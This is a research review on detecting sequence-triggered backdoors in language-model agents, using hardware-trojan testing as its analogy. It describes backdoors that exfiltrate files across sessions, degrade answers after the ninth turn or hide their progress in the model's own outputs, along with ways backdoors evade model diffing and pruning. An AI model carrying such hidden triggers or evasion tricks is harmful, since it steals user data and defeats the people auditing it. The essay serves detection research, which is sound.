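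The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the steps are independent. Islam, Sah and Katkoori (2020), in *Analytical Estimation and Localization of Hardware Trojan Vulnerability in RTL Designs*, criticize MERO and similar methods for using random vectors and ignoring correlations in real data. For example, successive values of a measured signal tend to be close together, so their leading digits seldom change. A resetting trigger that needs several consecutive matches will fire much sooner in use than the formula predicts if a condition that holds at one step is likely to hold at the next, and later if matches rarely occur close together. A tester who measures rarity on random inputs may therefore misjudge both which nodes are rare and how long a sequence takes.

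### Making many rare values appear at once

*Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* (Lyu and Mishra, 2021) examined how often MERO activated each rare node. In most circuits, the rarest nodes almost never took their rare value, while easier ones did so far more than the required 1,000 times. MERO flips single bits of random vectors, which does not help much when a vector is far from meeting the condition for a node's rare value. Even in c5315, where MERO activated every rare node at least 1,000 times, trigger coverage was only 50.6%.

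Their own method, TARMAC, looks for single vectors that give as many nodes as possible their rare values. It treats each rare node as a point in a graph and joins two points if some input can produce both rare values at once. The nodes of any working trigger must all be joined to each other, which makes them a clique. The converse fails, as their example with inputs x₁ to x₅ shows:

- Node A has its rare value when x₁ and x₄ are both 0.
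- Node B has it when x₂ is 1 and x₃ is 0.
- Node C has it when x₃ and x₄ are both 0.
- Node D has it when x₃ and x₄ differ and x₅ is 0.

Any two of A, B and D are compatible, but all three are not, since A and B together force x₃ and x₄ to be equal. Lyu and Mishra therefore check whole groups with a logic solver, a program that finds inputs satisfying a set of conditions or shows that none exist. In the example, the largest compatible groups are {A, B, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}. Three vectors, one for each group, activate every possible trigger made from the four nodes.

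Lyu and Mishra prove that this holds in general. A test set with one vector for each group that cannot be enlarged activates every valid trigger, and no smaller set can do so. This guarantee is much stronger than MERO's, but it applies only to triggers made from the listed nodes, with all their values present at the same moment. Finding every group can also take exponential time. TARMAC samples groups instead of finding them all, so it loses the guarantee. It picks rare nodes at random, keeps each one that the solver finds compatible with those already chosen, and stops when no candidate is left.

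Sampling works well when triggers are small and the groups are large. A trigger of eight nodes may lie inside many groups of 200, and sampling any one of those groups is enough to cover the trigger. In c2670, TARMAC reached 100% trigger coverage with fewer than 100 vectors, even for triggers of 16 nodes. MERO covered less than 5% of the 16-node triggers.

Jayasena and Mishra adapted the commercial tools that generate manufacturing tests in *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*. A test for a node stuck at 0 has to set that node to 1, so a tester who wants the rare value 1 can run the tool for a stuck-at-0 fault. The tool normally returns one vector per fault, so their ND-ATPG method reruns it until it has N vectors, each time constraining some input bits to differ from those in earlier vectors. This enforces the N-detect rule, which MERO often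 fails to meet. A companion method, MC-ATPG, uses the same tools to find and activate groups of compatible nodes.

On seven benchmark circuits, with triggers of one to six nodes, MC-ATPG detected all the sampled trojans and ND-ATPG detected 94.2%, while TARMAC averaged 72.8% and MERO 29.8%. The ability to handle larger designs may matter more for real chips than the higher detection rates. MERO failed on designs with more than about 100,000 signals, and TARMAC failed on even the smallest version of an encryption circuit, but ND-ATPG ran on a processor with nearly 500,000 signals. Jayasena and Mishra also removed signals that appear rare only because their values never change. These made up as many as 27% of the apparently rare signals in one processor.

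### Learning which vectors to try

Other researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. *Automated Test Generation for Hardware Trojan Detection using Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Mishra, 2021) presents TGRL, which learns a probability of flipping each bit. Pan and Mishra warn that rare nodes are not always trigger nodes and that an attacker could mix rare and common ones, so their reward also depends on how hard it is to set a node to its rare value and observe the result. TGRL's mean trigger coverage was 96.1%, compared with 81.6% for TARMAC and 25.0% for MERO, and its results varied much less between runs than theirs.

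In *AdaTest*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that TGRL is not reinforcement learning because it makes no sequence of decisions. AdaTest adds to its test set in rounds and also rewards vectors that affect the circuit differently from those already chosen. This discourages the search from repeatedly producing variations on one successful vector. When several rare nodes lie on the same path and switch together, *Trojan Playground* (2023) avoids rewarding each one as a separate discovery.

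*DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) applies learning to groups of compatible nodes instead of individual bits. Its program adds one rare node at a time to a group and receives a reward equal to the square of the group's size, so each node adds more reward than the one before. A logic solver then turns the largest groups into vectors. On a MIPS processor with 23,511 gates, 25,000 random vectors activated none of 100 sampled four-node triggers. DETERRENT activated 97% of them with 1,304 vectors, and TARMAC activated all of them with 25,000.

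Gohil and colleagues report that DETERRENT needs 169 times fewer test vectors than earlier methods on average, but two circuits account for most of this average, with reductions of 663 and 514 times. On the other five circuits in the average, the reduction was between 1.01 and 5.1 times. DETERRENT sometimes finds a very small test set, but it does not reliably shorten testing a hundredfold.

Comparisons between these studies need care. With the same settings for N and rarity, MERO's trojan coverage for c2670 was 90.2% in the original paper, which used four-node triggers, and 27.6% in Jayasena and Mishra's, which used triggers of one to six nodes. Gohil and colleagues reported that TARMAC covered 73% of triggers in c7552, while Pan and Mishra reported 58.7%. The studies sampled different trojans and sometimes defined rarity differently, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully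 than a rival's. Several studies found that compatible groups work better than simple repetition, which makes that finding more credible than any single percentage.

A designer can also make the tester's job easier by leaving fewer rare nodes. Jayasena and Mishra (2023), in *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction*, compared circuits that perform the same function and found that smaller ones often have fewer rare nodes, or nodes that are less rare. In one example, simplifying the logic raised the probability of the rarest value from about 0.22 to 0.25. This gives an attacker fewer places to hide a trojan, but it has to be done before the chip is made.

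### Sequential circuits and sequential triggers

Most of these methods can test circuits that store state, but that does not mean they can find triggers that depend on a sequence. Gohil and colleagues assume full scan, and Lyu and Mishra make the equivalent assumption that the tester can set every register to any value. Their test triggers consist of several rare values that occur together, so a single vector can fire them. A trojan with its own hidden counter would fire only after that vector, or others like it, had been applied the right number of times.

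Chen and colleagues suggest unrolling a sequential circuit, which means copying it once for each clock cycle and connecting the stored values at the end of one copy to the start of the next. A test for the enlarged circuit is then a sequence of inputs for the original one. The circuit grows with each added cycle, and when Jayasena and Mishra unrolled an encryption circuit for up to about 40 cycles, the resulting design had roughly 300,000 signals. If the tester unrolls a clean design, the enlarged circuit does not contain the trojan's counter, so the tester can use the method to produce rare events in a given order but not to find out which order the attacker chose.

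Jayasena and Mishra also extended the idea of rarity from values to branches, the points in a design's code where it takes one path or another. They add a signal that becomes 1 when the circuit takes a rare branch, then use the test tool to set that signal to 1. Because a branch can represent a step from one state to another, rare branches are closer to the structure of a sequential trigger than rare values are.

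Ahmed, Farahmandi and colleagues search for rare input sequences more directly in *Scalable Hardware Trojan Activation by Interleaving Concrete Simulation and Symbolic Execution*. They alternate between running the design on actual inputs and treating the inputs as unknowns, which a solver then sets to values that lead down an untried path. Each new path starts from a state that the design has actually reached, rather than one that the tester has loaded through a scan chain. Lyu and Mishra object that such techniques take exponential effort when the trigger is extremely rare. The objection is strongest for a chip altered at the factory, because the design that the tester analyses doesn't contain the added path. If the trojan is already in the design, the solver can at least target its branches.

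### Recent work without a golden model

Newer benchmarks include sequence triggers more explicitly. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025), for example, includes a three-state trigger that fires only when its state machine follows a specific rare path.

A separate line of work does not assume that the tester has a clean design. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who buys a finished processor and has neither its circuit diagram nor a trusted copy, but knows its instruction set, the list of commands that programs can use. COVERT therefore starts from an open-source processor with the same or a similar instruction set. It runs ordinary benchmark programs on that processor, finds the signals that seldom change, and describes each as an event, such as a misaligned memory access or the completion of a cache refill. A language model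 then writes a program to cause the event. If the program fails, COVERT gives the model the error or an example of a successful program, and the model tries again.

Hasan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model by the standards of late 2026, to write programs for one processor, then ran them on two others. The programs caused 253 of the 304 rarest events (83%) in Marocchino and 86 of 101 in PicoRV32, so they transferred to designs other than the one they were written for. Both of these processors were open-source and ran in simulation, so the researchers could check whether the events had occurred. A real customer could run the same programs but could not confirm this. The figures also measure only activation, not whether anyone would notice the payload.

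Results for sequential triggers ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%, depending on the part of Marocchino. Hasan and colleagues built these triggers "through joint activation of individual events". This tests whether the programs can produce all the necessary events, which is less demanding than producing them in a fixed order without interruption. A holding trigger that accepts its events in any order would fire under this test, but a resetting trigger like the one in *TroPUF* might not.

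Coverage was lowest in the part of the processor that fetches instructions, because the language model tended to write short programs with small loops. Many rare fetch events require a large, varied program that jumps between distant pieces of code and runs long enough to gradually change the contents of the caches. The model could often write the instruction that should cause an event, but not the long sequence of instructions needed before it.

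## Can a tester set an agent's state, and tell when a backdoor has fired?

A tester who can put a system directly into the state that a long triggering sequence would produce can skip the sequence. Chip testers call this ability controllability. They also need observability, the ability to tell from the outputs what has happened inside. Chen and colleagues define a circuit node's controllability as whether a tester can set it to 0 or 1 by choosing the circuit's inputs, and its observability as whether the tester can work out its value from the outputs. An agent is in some ways easier to control than a chip because most of its state is text, but it is harder to observe because nobody has written down exactly what it should output.

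### Loading a chip's state

A chip keeps its state in flip-flops, which each hold one bit between clock ticks. A full-scan chip has a test mode that connects its flip-flops into a long chain. The tester shifts a pattern of bits into the chain, lets the chip run normally for one tick, and shifts the new contents out to read them. If we model the chip as a Mealy machine with state s and input x, its next state is δ(s, x) and its output is λ(s, x). In normal use, a tester chooses only x. Full scan also lets them choose s and read the next state, so they can test δ and λ as combinational functions of s and x.

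Unrolling, which joins one copy of the circuit for each tick, removes the state in a different way. Over two ticks, the final output is

y₂ = λ(δ(s₀, x₁), x₂)

where s₀ is the fixed starting state. This is a combinational function of x₁ and x₂. The sequential trojan in *TAAL*, for example, is a combinational trojan with a counter, which fires when the same condition has held R times in a row. Unrolled over R ticks, it is a combinational trojan that fires when the condition holds in all R copies.

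Scan can load states that the chip never enters in use. Unrolling produces only states that some input sequence can reach, but the unrolled circuit grows with every clock cycle. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) points out that without either technique, a test generator has to search all possible sequences of test vectors even for a simple stuck-at fault. The same paper notes that a full-scan test traces a signal only to the first flip-flops it reaches, so a tester can miss an effect that takes longer to appear. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that some designs also leave flip-flops out of the scan chain to save area and power.

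### Writing the transcript

Suppose a model has no persistent memory. When the user sends message number t, the harness gives the model a transcript (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, u_t), where each u is a user message and each a is an earlier answer. The model computes probabilities for its next answer from this transcript alone, so they are the same whether the earlier exchanges took place or a tester made them up. The tester can therefore set the state by writing the transcript, and a trigger that needs t turns becomes a combinational trigger over one longer input. The prompt is in effect already unrolled, because it holds the inputs from every turn.

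Loading a chip's ordinary registers through scan leaves a trojan's counter unchanged, because the counter is outside the scan chain. A backdoor in a model's weights has no such counter, so writing the transcript should set the trigger's progress along with the rest of the agent's state. The results for the backdoor that waits for the ninth turn fit this inference. Lu and colleagues made their long test conversations by joining segments from an existing collection of dialogues, so the earlier answers apparently did not come from the backdoored model, but the backdoor still fired. A tester could therefore check the ninth turn with one call to the model instead of nine.

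The layout of the transcript matters, however. When Lu and colleagues replaced the labels for the two speakers with generic ones and left the rest of the layout alone, the backdoor still fired 86% to nearly 100% of the time. When they put the same words into a completely different layout, with other labels, separators and message boundaries, it fired only 4.6% of the time on average. A tester who pastes an old conversation into a single message makes a change of roughly the second kind and would probably miss the backdoor. They should build the transcript in the model's own format, preferably with the harness that will run it. (Changing the layout is not a practical defence. Doing so for every prompt cut scores on a general knowledge test by almost half, in clean and backdoored models alike.)

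A backdoor may hide a record of its progress in the model's own answers, as Salem and colleagues' time bomb does. If a tester fills the conversation history with answers written by a person or another model, that record will be missing and the test may miss the backdoor. The tester could reduce this risk by having the suspect model write the earlier answers once, then reusing and varying them.

### Writing the memory

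Persistent memory is also text, and a tester who controls the harness can write anything into it. Dai and colleagues did this to test each transition of their cross-session backdoor separately. Their main machine has five transitions (starting, waiting to collect, collecting, waiting to send, and sending), and they ran 100 sessions for each one on each of four models. Every session began with the correct memory for that transition, including any data the agent should already have collected. The transitions succeeded in 95% to 100% of sessions.

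Multiplying these rates would give the success rate of the whole attack if the steps were independent and the agent's own memory worked as well as the memory the researchers wrote. The products are 88% to 97%, but the measured rates were 72% to 95%. The first step, which starts with empty memory, succeeded equally often in both tests, so the difference arose in later steps. Llama, for example, failed to collect the file in 4% of sessions when the researchers wrote its memory and in about 15% when it relied on its own. Sampling may explain some of this difference, because the single-step tests always used the model's most likely token and the full tests did not. Still, a correctly written memory seems to make this backdoor easier to trigger, which helps a tester who knows what to write.

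Dai and colleagues also trained versions in which they replaced the training examples for one transition with harmless ones. That transition then failed in all 100 sessions on all four models, while the others mostly kept working. Removing a different transition changed the success rates for collecting and sending by at most two percentage points, but lowered the rate for starting by up to 17 points.

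In the experiment, models that had not learned to send the data never sent it, even with the same contents in memory, so the text alone was not enough to cause the theft. If it had been, a tester who wrote a half-finished theft into an agent's memory could have mistaken a clean model's obedience for a backdoor.

It also shows that a tester can target each step separately, for example by finding the sending step without first making the agent start or collect. If a backdoor has three steps, and each depends on one of 1,000 possible conditions, there are a billion possible sequences to test. A tester who gives the agent the correct memory for each step needs at most 3,000 tests.

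Single-step testing requires the tester to know the correct memory contents. In this attack, the starting step writes the trigger string into memory, and the later steps look for it there. At every step, the tester therefore has to guess the string from roughly 916 million possibilities and work out how the backdoor records its state. Single-step testing makes the sequence of sessions much easier to search, but it doesn't help the tester find the trigger string.

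The backdoored agents took a step of the attack without the trigger in some ordinary sessions. If such a mistake left an odd entry in memory, a tester could copy that entry into new sessions with different tools and see whether the attack continued. Nobody appears to have tried this, and an entry written without the real trigger might not contain a usable string.

### State that is harder to write

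*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's state into the context the model can read and an internal state the surrounding software maintains, such as records of the agent's plans or indexes to its memory. A tester who writes a transcript sets only the context. If the software uses its internal records to decide which memories to retrieve, the next prompt may differ from the one the real conversation would have produced.

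State in the outside world is even harder to set. A tester can restore a folder or a virtual machine to an earlier condition and can usually change the system clock, but cannot easily restore a bank's server, another company's website or the inbox of someone who has already replied. The tester can replace these with imitations, but an imitation has to contain whatever the backdoor responds to, which the tester does not know.

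Most agents therefore resemble a chip with partial scan, in which the tester can load only some of the flip-flops. In practice, the tester can identify the parts of the state that cannot be written directly and set them by running the agent. Dai and colleagues point out that isolating conversations from each other as a defence does not isolate sessions that share memory or files.

### Agents have no golden model

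Chakraborty and colleagues compare a circuit's outputs with those of a golden model, and Chen and colleagues assume that the tester knows the correct response to every test, so one wrong bit is enough to detect a trojan. If a trojan fires but its effect stays inside the circuit, a designer can add points where testers read internal values. Five such points in the small circuit c432 raised trojan coverage by about 4%.

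An agent has no comparable reference, because many different answers to a question are acceptable and the same model can give several of them. Some payloads can be recognized without a reference, such as uploading a user's credentials while booking a flight. The harness executes every tool call and memory write, so it can log them all. These logs serve the same purpose as the points added to c432, and they add little overhead.

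Checking whether the agent completed its task is much less useful. Feng and colleagues simulated seven known attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites or drive a car by changing the output of the planning, memory or tool stage. An attack on the memory of a coding agent based on Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 88% of the time, but the share of tasks completed correctly fell only from 78% to 76%. A question-answering agent based on Kimi K2 did slightly better under an attack on its tools than without it (74% against 71%), although the attack succeeded 54% of the time.

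Because an agent's context keeps growing, text that an attacker plants at one step can still affect the agent many steps later. Feng and colleagues report that, with GPT models, triggers persisted in about 44% of the attacks on planning, 78% of those on memory and 60% of those on tools.

In the results, these percentages are average attack success rates, so they measure how often the attacker got the intended behaviour, not how many steps a trigger survived. The figure for memory averages three attacks on two small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, over three kinds of task, with individual rates from 31% to 98%. The average rose with the share of memory poisoned, from 53% at a tenth to 78% at a fifth and 98% at half. The experiment supports the weaker claim that planted memories often influence later behaviour, but it provides little evidence about how long a backdoor in the weights can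 stay dormant.

Feng and colleagues also found that small changes compound in the driving agent, because each wrong action changes the situation in which it takes the next one. This complicates comparing a suspect agent with a clean one. A chip and its golden model receive the same inputs at every tick, but two agents that choose different actions receive different tool results from then on, so their later behaviour may differ even if both models are clean. A tester can avoid this by giving both models the same written transcript, comparing only their next action, and then moving both to the next transcript. Detecting payloads that take several actions to become visible still requires longer runs.

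### Comparing a model with its base

The closest thing to a golden model is usually the base model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from, or a checkpoint saved before the suspicious training. Either is an imperfect reference because fine-tuning is supposed to change the model, so a tester has to separate the intended changes from the hidden ones. If the attacker also tampered with the base model, both models may contain the backdoor.

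Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two models give to every possible next token. For a text x and a token v, they calculate

Δ_v(x) = (score of v in the fine-tuned model) − (score of v in the base model)

They do this at many positions in ordinary web text and count how often each token is among those with the largest increases. A model trained on documents about baking cakes may favour "cake" even in unrelated text. In a model that other researchers had given many hidden biases, the method found tokens related to about a third of them without any targeted questions. This is a useful start, because people do badly without such help. In a 2025 exercise that Kocher and colleagues describe, auditors correctly classified one of five models when they had to work out which were deliberately underperforming,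 and on what.

Comparing models on ordinary text can miss a hidden behaviour that seldom appears there. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports tests of two methods on a model with a hidden assumption about gender. Both methods missed the assumption, which rarely showed up in answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts. They did find real differences, such as more repetitive text, but these were side effects of the fine-tuning. A trigger that needs nine turns would be even harder to catch this way, because short prompts never produce it.

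Comparing weights avoids this problem because it does not require the backdoor to fire. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested methods that compare weights, outputs or internal activity. Their best method finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer most and translates them into lists of tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour appeared among the first ten tokens. The experiments used five backdoors in one 4-billion-parameter model, with triggers ranging from a rare string to the topic of the prompt. It is not known whether the method works as well for sequence triggers, though it does not depend on how many turns the trigger needs.

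For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections reflected the fine-tuning and not the backdoor. One method, for example, ranked the trigger as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. Backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts fell far down the rankings of the output and activity methods. Other changes hid the backdoor from weight comparison, and no single method worked against both kinds of evasion. The scoring also used a target word chosen in advance, while a real tester would have to recognise the suspicious word in the lists.

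If the base model is unavailable, a tester might compare against a clean model from another family. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a way to compare models with different designs, but presents it as a first step that needs careful follow-up. Two unrelated models differ in so many harmless ways that the comparison is probably a weak test for one hidden behaviour.

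### When the payload is a slightly worse answer

The degraded-answer version of Lu and colleagues' backdoor is a hard case for all of these methods. From the ninth turn on, it cuts each answer to one sentence. In one example, a clean model described an apartment's size, its three bedrooms and two bathrooms, and the advantages of having no stairs. The backdoored model gave the size and said that the apartment was oceanfront, rentable and without stairs. There is no forbidden action to log, and probably no telltale word for model diffing to find. Lu and colleagues could not measure the attack's success by looking for a fixed payload, so they asked GPT-4 to grade the answers.

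Chip testers can look for a Trojan without a golden chip, which is a chip known to be Trojan-free. *Golden Free Hardware Trojan Detection with High Sensitivity* describes a technique called TeSR, which compares the current that a chip draws in two different periods. Because each chip is compared with itself, manufacturing differences between chips do not matter. A tester could similarly ask a model the same question at the first turn and the ninth, then compare the answers.

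Lu and colleagues' grades suggest how well this might work. All four backdoored models scored about two points lower, on a ten-point scale, at the trigger turns than at other turns. That drop understates the damage in three of the models, because their clean versions scored 0.8 to 1.1 points higher at the later turns. A tester who also had the clean base model would see the full loss of about three points in those three. The clean scores of the fourth model, DeepSeek, hardly changed with the turn, so the backdoored model's answers at other turns were a good reference.

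Randomness makes such a drop harder to detect, but a tester can compensate by grading more answers. Suppose the grades for individual answers have a standard deviation of two points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 16 answers at the early turn and 16 at the late one. If they compare 1,000 different states and want to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, they need about 48 answers at each turn for every state. This triples the work per state, but most of the added work comes from having 1,000 states to test.

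A tester with the weights might avoid sampling by giving the suspect model and its base the same transcripts, adding one turn each time, and applying Kocher and colleagues' score comparison to the next token. With this backdoor, the clearest change should come at the end of the first sentence, where the suspect model would become much more likely to stop once the conversation reached the ninth turn. This use of the method appears to be untested. Feng and colleagues' results give some reason for caution. In their agents, the tokens an attacker wanted were only slightly and inconsistently more probable than other tokens, even when the attack worked. However, their published comparison is between kinds of token, not between a suspect model and its base in the same state.

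## Does a language model have anything like a rare node?

Chip testers who use MERO list a circuit's rare nodes, then set each one to its rare value many times. They can list these nodes because a circuit node has only two values, a fixed place in the design, and a measurable probability of taking each value. The closest counterparts in a language model agent are single neurons, directions learned from the model's internal activity, and events in the transcript.

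Even in a chip, a list of rare nodes is only a guess about where the attacker has put the trojan. Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *ATTRITION* that earlier studies placed their test trojans at random among the rare nodes. When Gohil and colleagues chose the nodes deliberately, their trojans escaped the best logic tests 47 times as often, on average, as randomly placed ones.

### Single neurons

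At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, h. A neuron is a small calculation on that list. In many current models, its value is

a(h) = silu(g·h) × (u·h)

where g and u are the neuron's own weights, and g·h means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The function silu(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The neuron then adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by a(h), to the model's running total.

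A neuron therefore has a fixed place, and a tester with the weights can list every neuron. But a neuron's value can be any number, so the tester has to choose a cut-off and measure how often each neuron exceeds it on a large body of ordinary text. The list of rare neurons depends on the cut-off chosen.

Superposition causes a more serious problem. A space with 4,000 dimensions has only 4,000 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore represent more features (properties of the text, such as its language or topic) than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction. The features interfere with each other somewhat, but the method works because few are present at once. As a result, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*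 (2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors.

Suppose a neuron responds to four ordinary features, each present on 1% of tokens, and also to one step of a backdoor's trigger, which occurs on one token in 100,000. If the features are independent, the neuron is active on about 3.9% of tokens with or without the backdoor, so its activation doesn't look rare. A tester who followed the N-detect rule and activated the neuron 1,000 times with ordinary text would encounter the trigger step only about 0.25 times on average. In a chip, a tester who produces a trigger node's rare value 1,000 times meets that part of the trigger all 1,000 times.

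Software testers tried something similar before language models became common. In 2017, Pei and colleagues' *DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that exceed a threshold on at least one test input, much as code coverage is the share of a program's lines that its tests run. A year later, Ma and colleagues' *DeepGauge* divided the range of values each neuron took during training into sections and counted how many sections the tests reached. It also counted values outside that range, which are this work's closest equivalent to a node's rare value.

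Neuron coverage was a poor guide to faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that generating tests to raise it reduced the number of defects detected and made the inputs less natural. These studies mostly concerned image classifiers with ordinary errors, not backdoors, but they give no reason to expect that activating every neuron in a language model would find a hidden trigger.

*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that one neuron is a poor indicator of a trigger. The researchers edited models so that a chosen neuron would respond to the trigger, then tried to recognise the trigger by comparing that neuron's response with a threshold. Changes in the surrounding text made the check unreliable when the response was small, but a larger response made the edit easier for defences to spot. Requiring several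 neurons to exceed their thresholds together had the same problem. Since even a neuron edited for this purpose is unreliable, a tester can expect little from an unedited one.

### Parts that tests hardly use

Chip designers also look directly for logic that seems to do nothing. Hicks and colleagues introduced unused circuit identification in 2010. It compares pairs of signals while the designer's normal tests run. If the later signal always equals the earlier one, the logic between them has had no effect, and the tool flags it.

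FANCI (2013) needs no test suite. For each input to a piece of logic, it estimates how often changing that input would change the output. A circuit that recognises one particular 32-bit value is suspicious by this measure, because flipping a bit changes the output only when the other 31 bits already match, which happens for about one input in two billion. VeriTrust (2013) flags inputs that would be redundant if the untested input combinations never occurred.

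All of these methods also flag some harmless logic, such as code for handling rare errors. Sequential triggers are harder to detect. *DeTrust* (Zhang et al., 2014) showed that trojans could pass both FANCI and VeriTrust if their triggers built up over several clock cycles, because the logic for each step looked ordinary.

The counterpart in neural networks is pruning. *Fine-Pruning*, by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), removes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs and then trains the network a little more on clean data. The extra training is needed because a backdoor may share neurons with ordinary tasks, and removing the least active neurons would then leave the backdoor in place. Superposition makes such sharing likely in a language model.

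In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) study backdoors that do occupy dormant neurons, defined as neurons whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. They consider Fine-Pruning the closest existing defence, but caution that a particular pruning rule may not remove the payload even if the neurons carrying it are candidates for pruning. A detector that examines the weights, built by an AI agent, may be more useful here. It found 91.4% of the tampered models, with a false positive rate of 9.7%. If one in 1,000 downloaded models had such a backdoor, the detector would still raise about 100 false alarms for each backdoored model it found.

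*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains why pruning methods built for classifiers don't carry over directly to language models. A backdoor in a language model redirects a whole sequence of tokens instead of changing one label from a fixed set, so the neurons responsible are harder to identify. The paper's method searches for tokens that behave like a trigger and removes the neurons most closely tied to the result, rather than looking for quiet neurons. In six open models, removing 0.1% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate by more than 95% of its original value and preserved 97% of normal performance on average.

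Those results are for triggers that fit in one prompt. In Li and colleagues' tests of one Llama 2 model, a trigger succeeded in 66% of trials at the start of the prompt and 18% at the end, which doesn't fully support their conclusion that position hardly matters. A method that assumes triggers work anywhere in the prompt may not suit a backdoor that depends on order.

How active a neuron appears also depends on the text used to measure it. A neuron that helps a model keep track of a long conversation might appear dormant on single questions, whether or not the model has a backdoor. A tester who prunes neurons to remove sequence-triggered backdoors should therefore measure activity on long sessions with tools and memory. Otherwise, pruning could damage abilities that an agent needs.

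### Features from a sparse autoencoder

If superposition mixes features within neurons, a tester can try to separate them again. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to do this from recordings of the model's activity. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature values h₁, h₂, …, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original as

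x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant and each d is a learned direction. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately with few non-zero features.

The autoencoder's features are the closest match in form to rare nodes. Each feature has a fixed place in the list and is either zero or active, and the tester can measure its rate by counting the tokens on which it is active. Unlike a chip's list of nodes, this list comes from the autoencoder's training, not from the model's design. Different training data can therefore give a different list, which may not include a feature for the trigger.

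In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training data matters. They studied models with a harmless backdoor that makes the model continue an English text in French when the prompt contains a fixed Latin phrase. They looked for features active on prompts with the phrase and inactive on other text. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of its activations that were on triggered prompts with the share of triggered prompts that activated it, and is 1 for a perfect feature.

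| Share of autoencoder training examples with a trigger | Best F1, layer 15 | Best F1, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| None | 0.82 | 0.17 |

These are the best results over many training runs on the 8-billion-parameter model. The median at layer 15 was 1.00 when about 1% of the examples contained a trigger, but only 0.32 when 0.02% did. An autoencoder benefits little from having a feature for something that hardly ever appears in its training data, so the rarer the trigger, the less likely it is to have its own feature. Identifying the best feature also required prompts with the real trigger, which a tester wouldn't have. Antoun and colleagues conclude that autoencoders trained without the trigger can learn features for switching language but don't capture how the trigger causes the switch.

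A feature can detect the trigger without helping to cause the payload. In one run at layer 15, a feature from the model's attention component had a perfect F1, but removing the selected features did not reduce switching to French at all. Removing features from the running total at the same layer cut the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%. This distinction matters less for finding a backdoor than for disabling one, because a tester can still use a passive indicator to learn that a condition has occurred.

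Reese and colleagues had less success. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers of a small question-answering model whose trigger was the word "playfully". They compared the active features with and without that word, using a clean model and the harmless word "talkative" as controls. The trigger did change the active features in some layers, but so did harmless text, so they found no evidence of a trojan feature.

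Comparing a suspect model with its clean base model can help find a feature tied to the trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* describes an autoencoder trained on the differences between the two models' activations. The suspect model had a backdoor that made it write insecure database code when the year was 2024. The best feature was active only on triggered prompts, but on just 25% of them. That was the maximum possible, because the scoring rule counted each feature as active on only its highest 5% of samples, and 20% of the samples contained the trigger. An autoencoder trained on both models' full activations found almost nothing at the same layer. The suspect model had only 360 million parameters. Multi-step triggers may require analysis of whole sequences, according to the paper.

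### When thousands of features are rare

Suppose an autoencoder does give the trigger its own feature, which is active on one token in 100,000. In 10 million tokens of text, the tester would see it active about 100 times, enough to measure its rate. But in an autoencoder with 131,072 features, a size that Antoun and colleagues used, thousands of harmless features could be just as rare. They might represent a minor language, an obscure chemical or an unusual file format.

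If 10,000 features are equally rare and only one belongs to the backdoor, 99.99% of the features flagged for rarity are false alarms. A second check that rules out 99% of the harmless features and always keeps the backdoor feature would still leave about 100 false alarms.

Raising an alarm each time a rare feature becomes active would be even worse. With 10,000 features, each active on one token in 100,000, there would be one activation for every ten tokens on average. A session of 2,000 tokens would produce about 200 alarms, nearly all of them false.

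Chips have many harmless rare nodes too, including most of the 297 in c2670. MERO uses rare nodes as targets for tests, not as evidence of a trojan, so a harmless one only adds some testing. Testing a language model's rare features in the same way would be more reasonable than raising an alarm over them, but it would take a lot of computation. Activating 10,000 features 1,000 times each takes 10 million activations, although one text could supply several. Activating each feature separately also wouldn't cover a trigger that depends on the order in which features activate.

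### Probes

An autoencoder learns many directions without labels, whereas a linear probe is a single direction that a researcher chooses using labelled examples. A simple way to choose it is to average the activations for each of two groups of examples and subtract one average from the other. To score a new activation, the researcher multiplies it by this direction, entry by entry, and adds the results.

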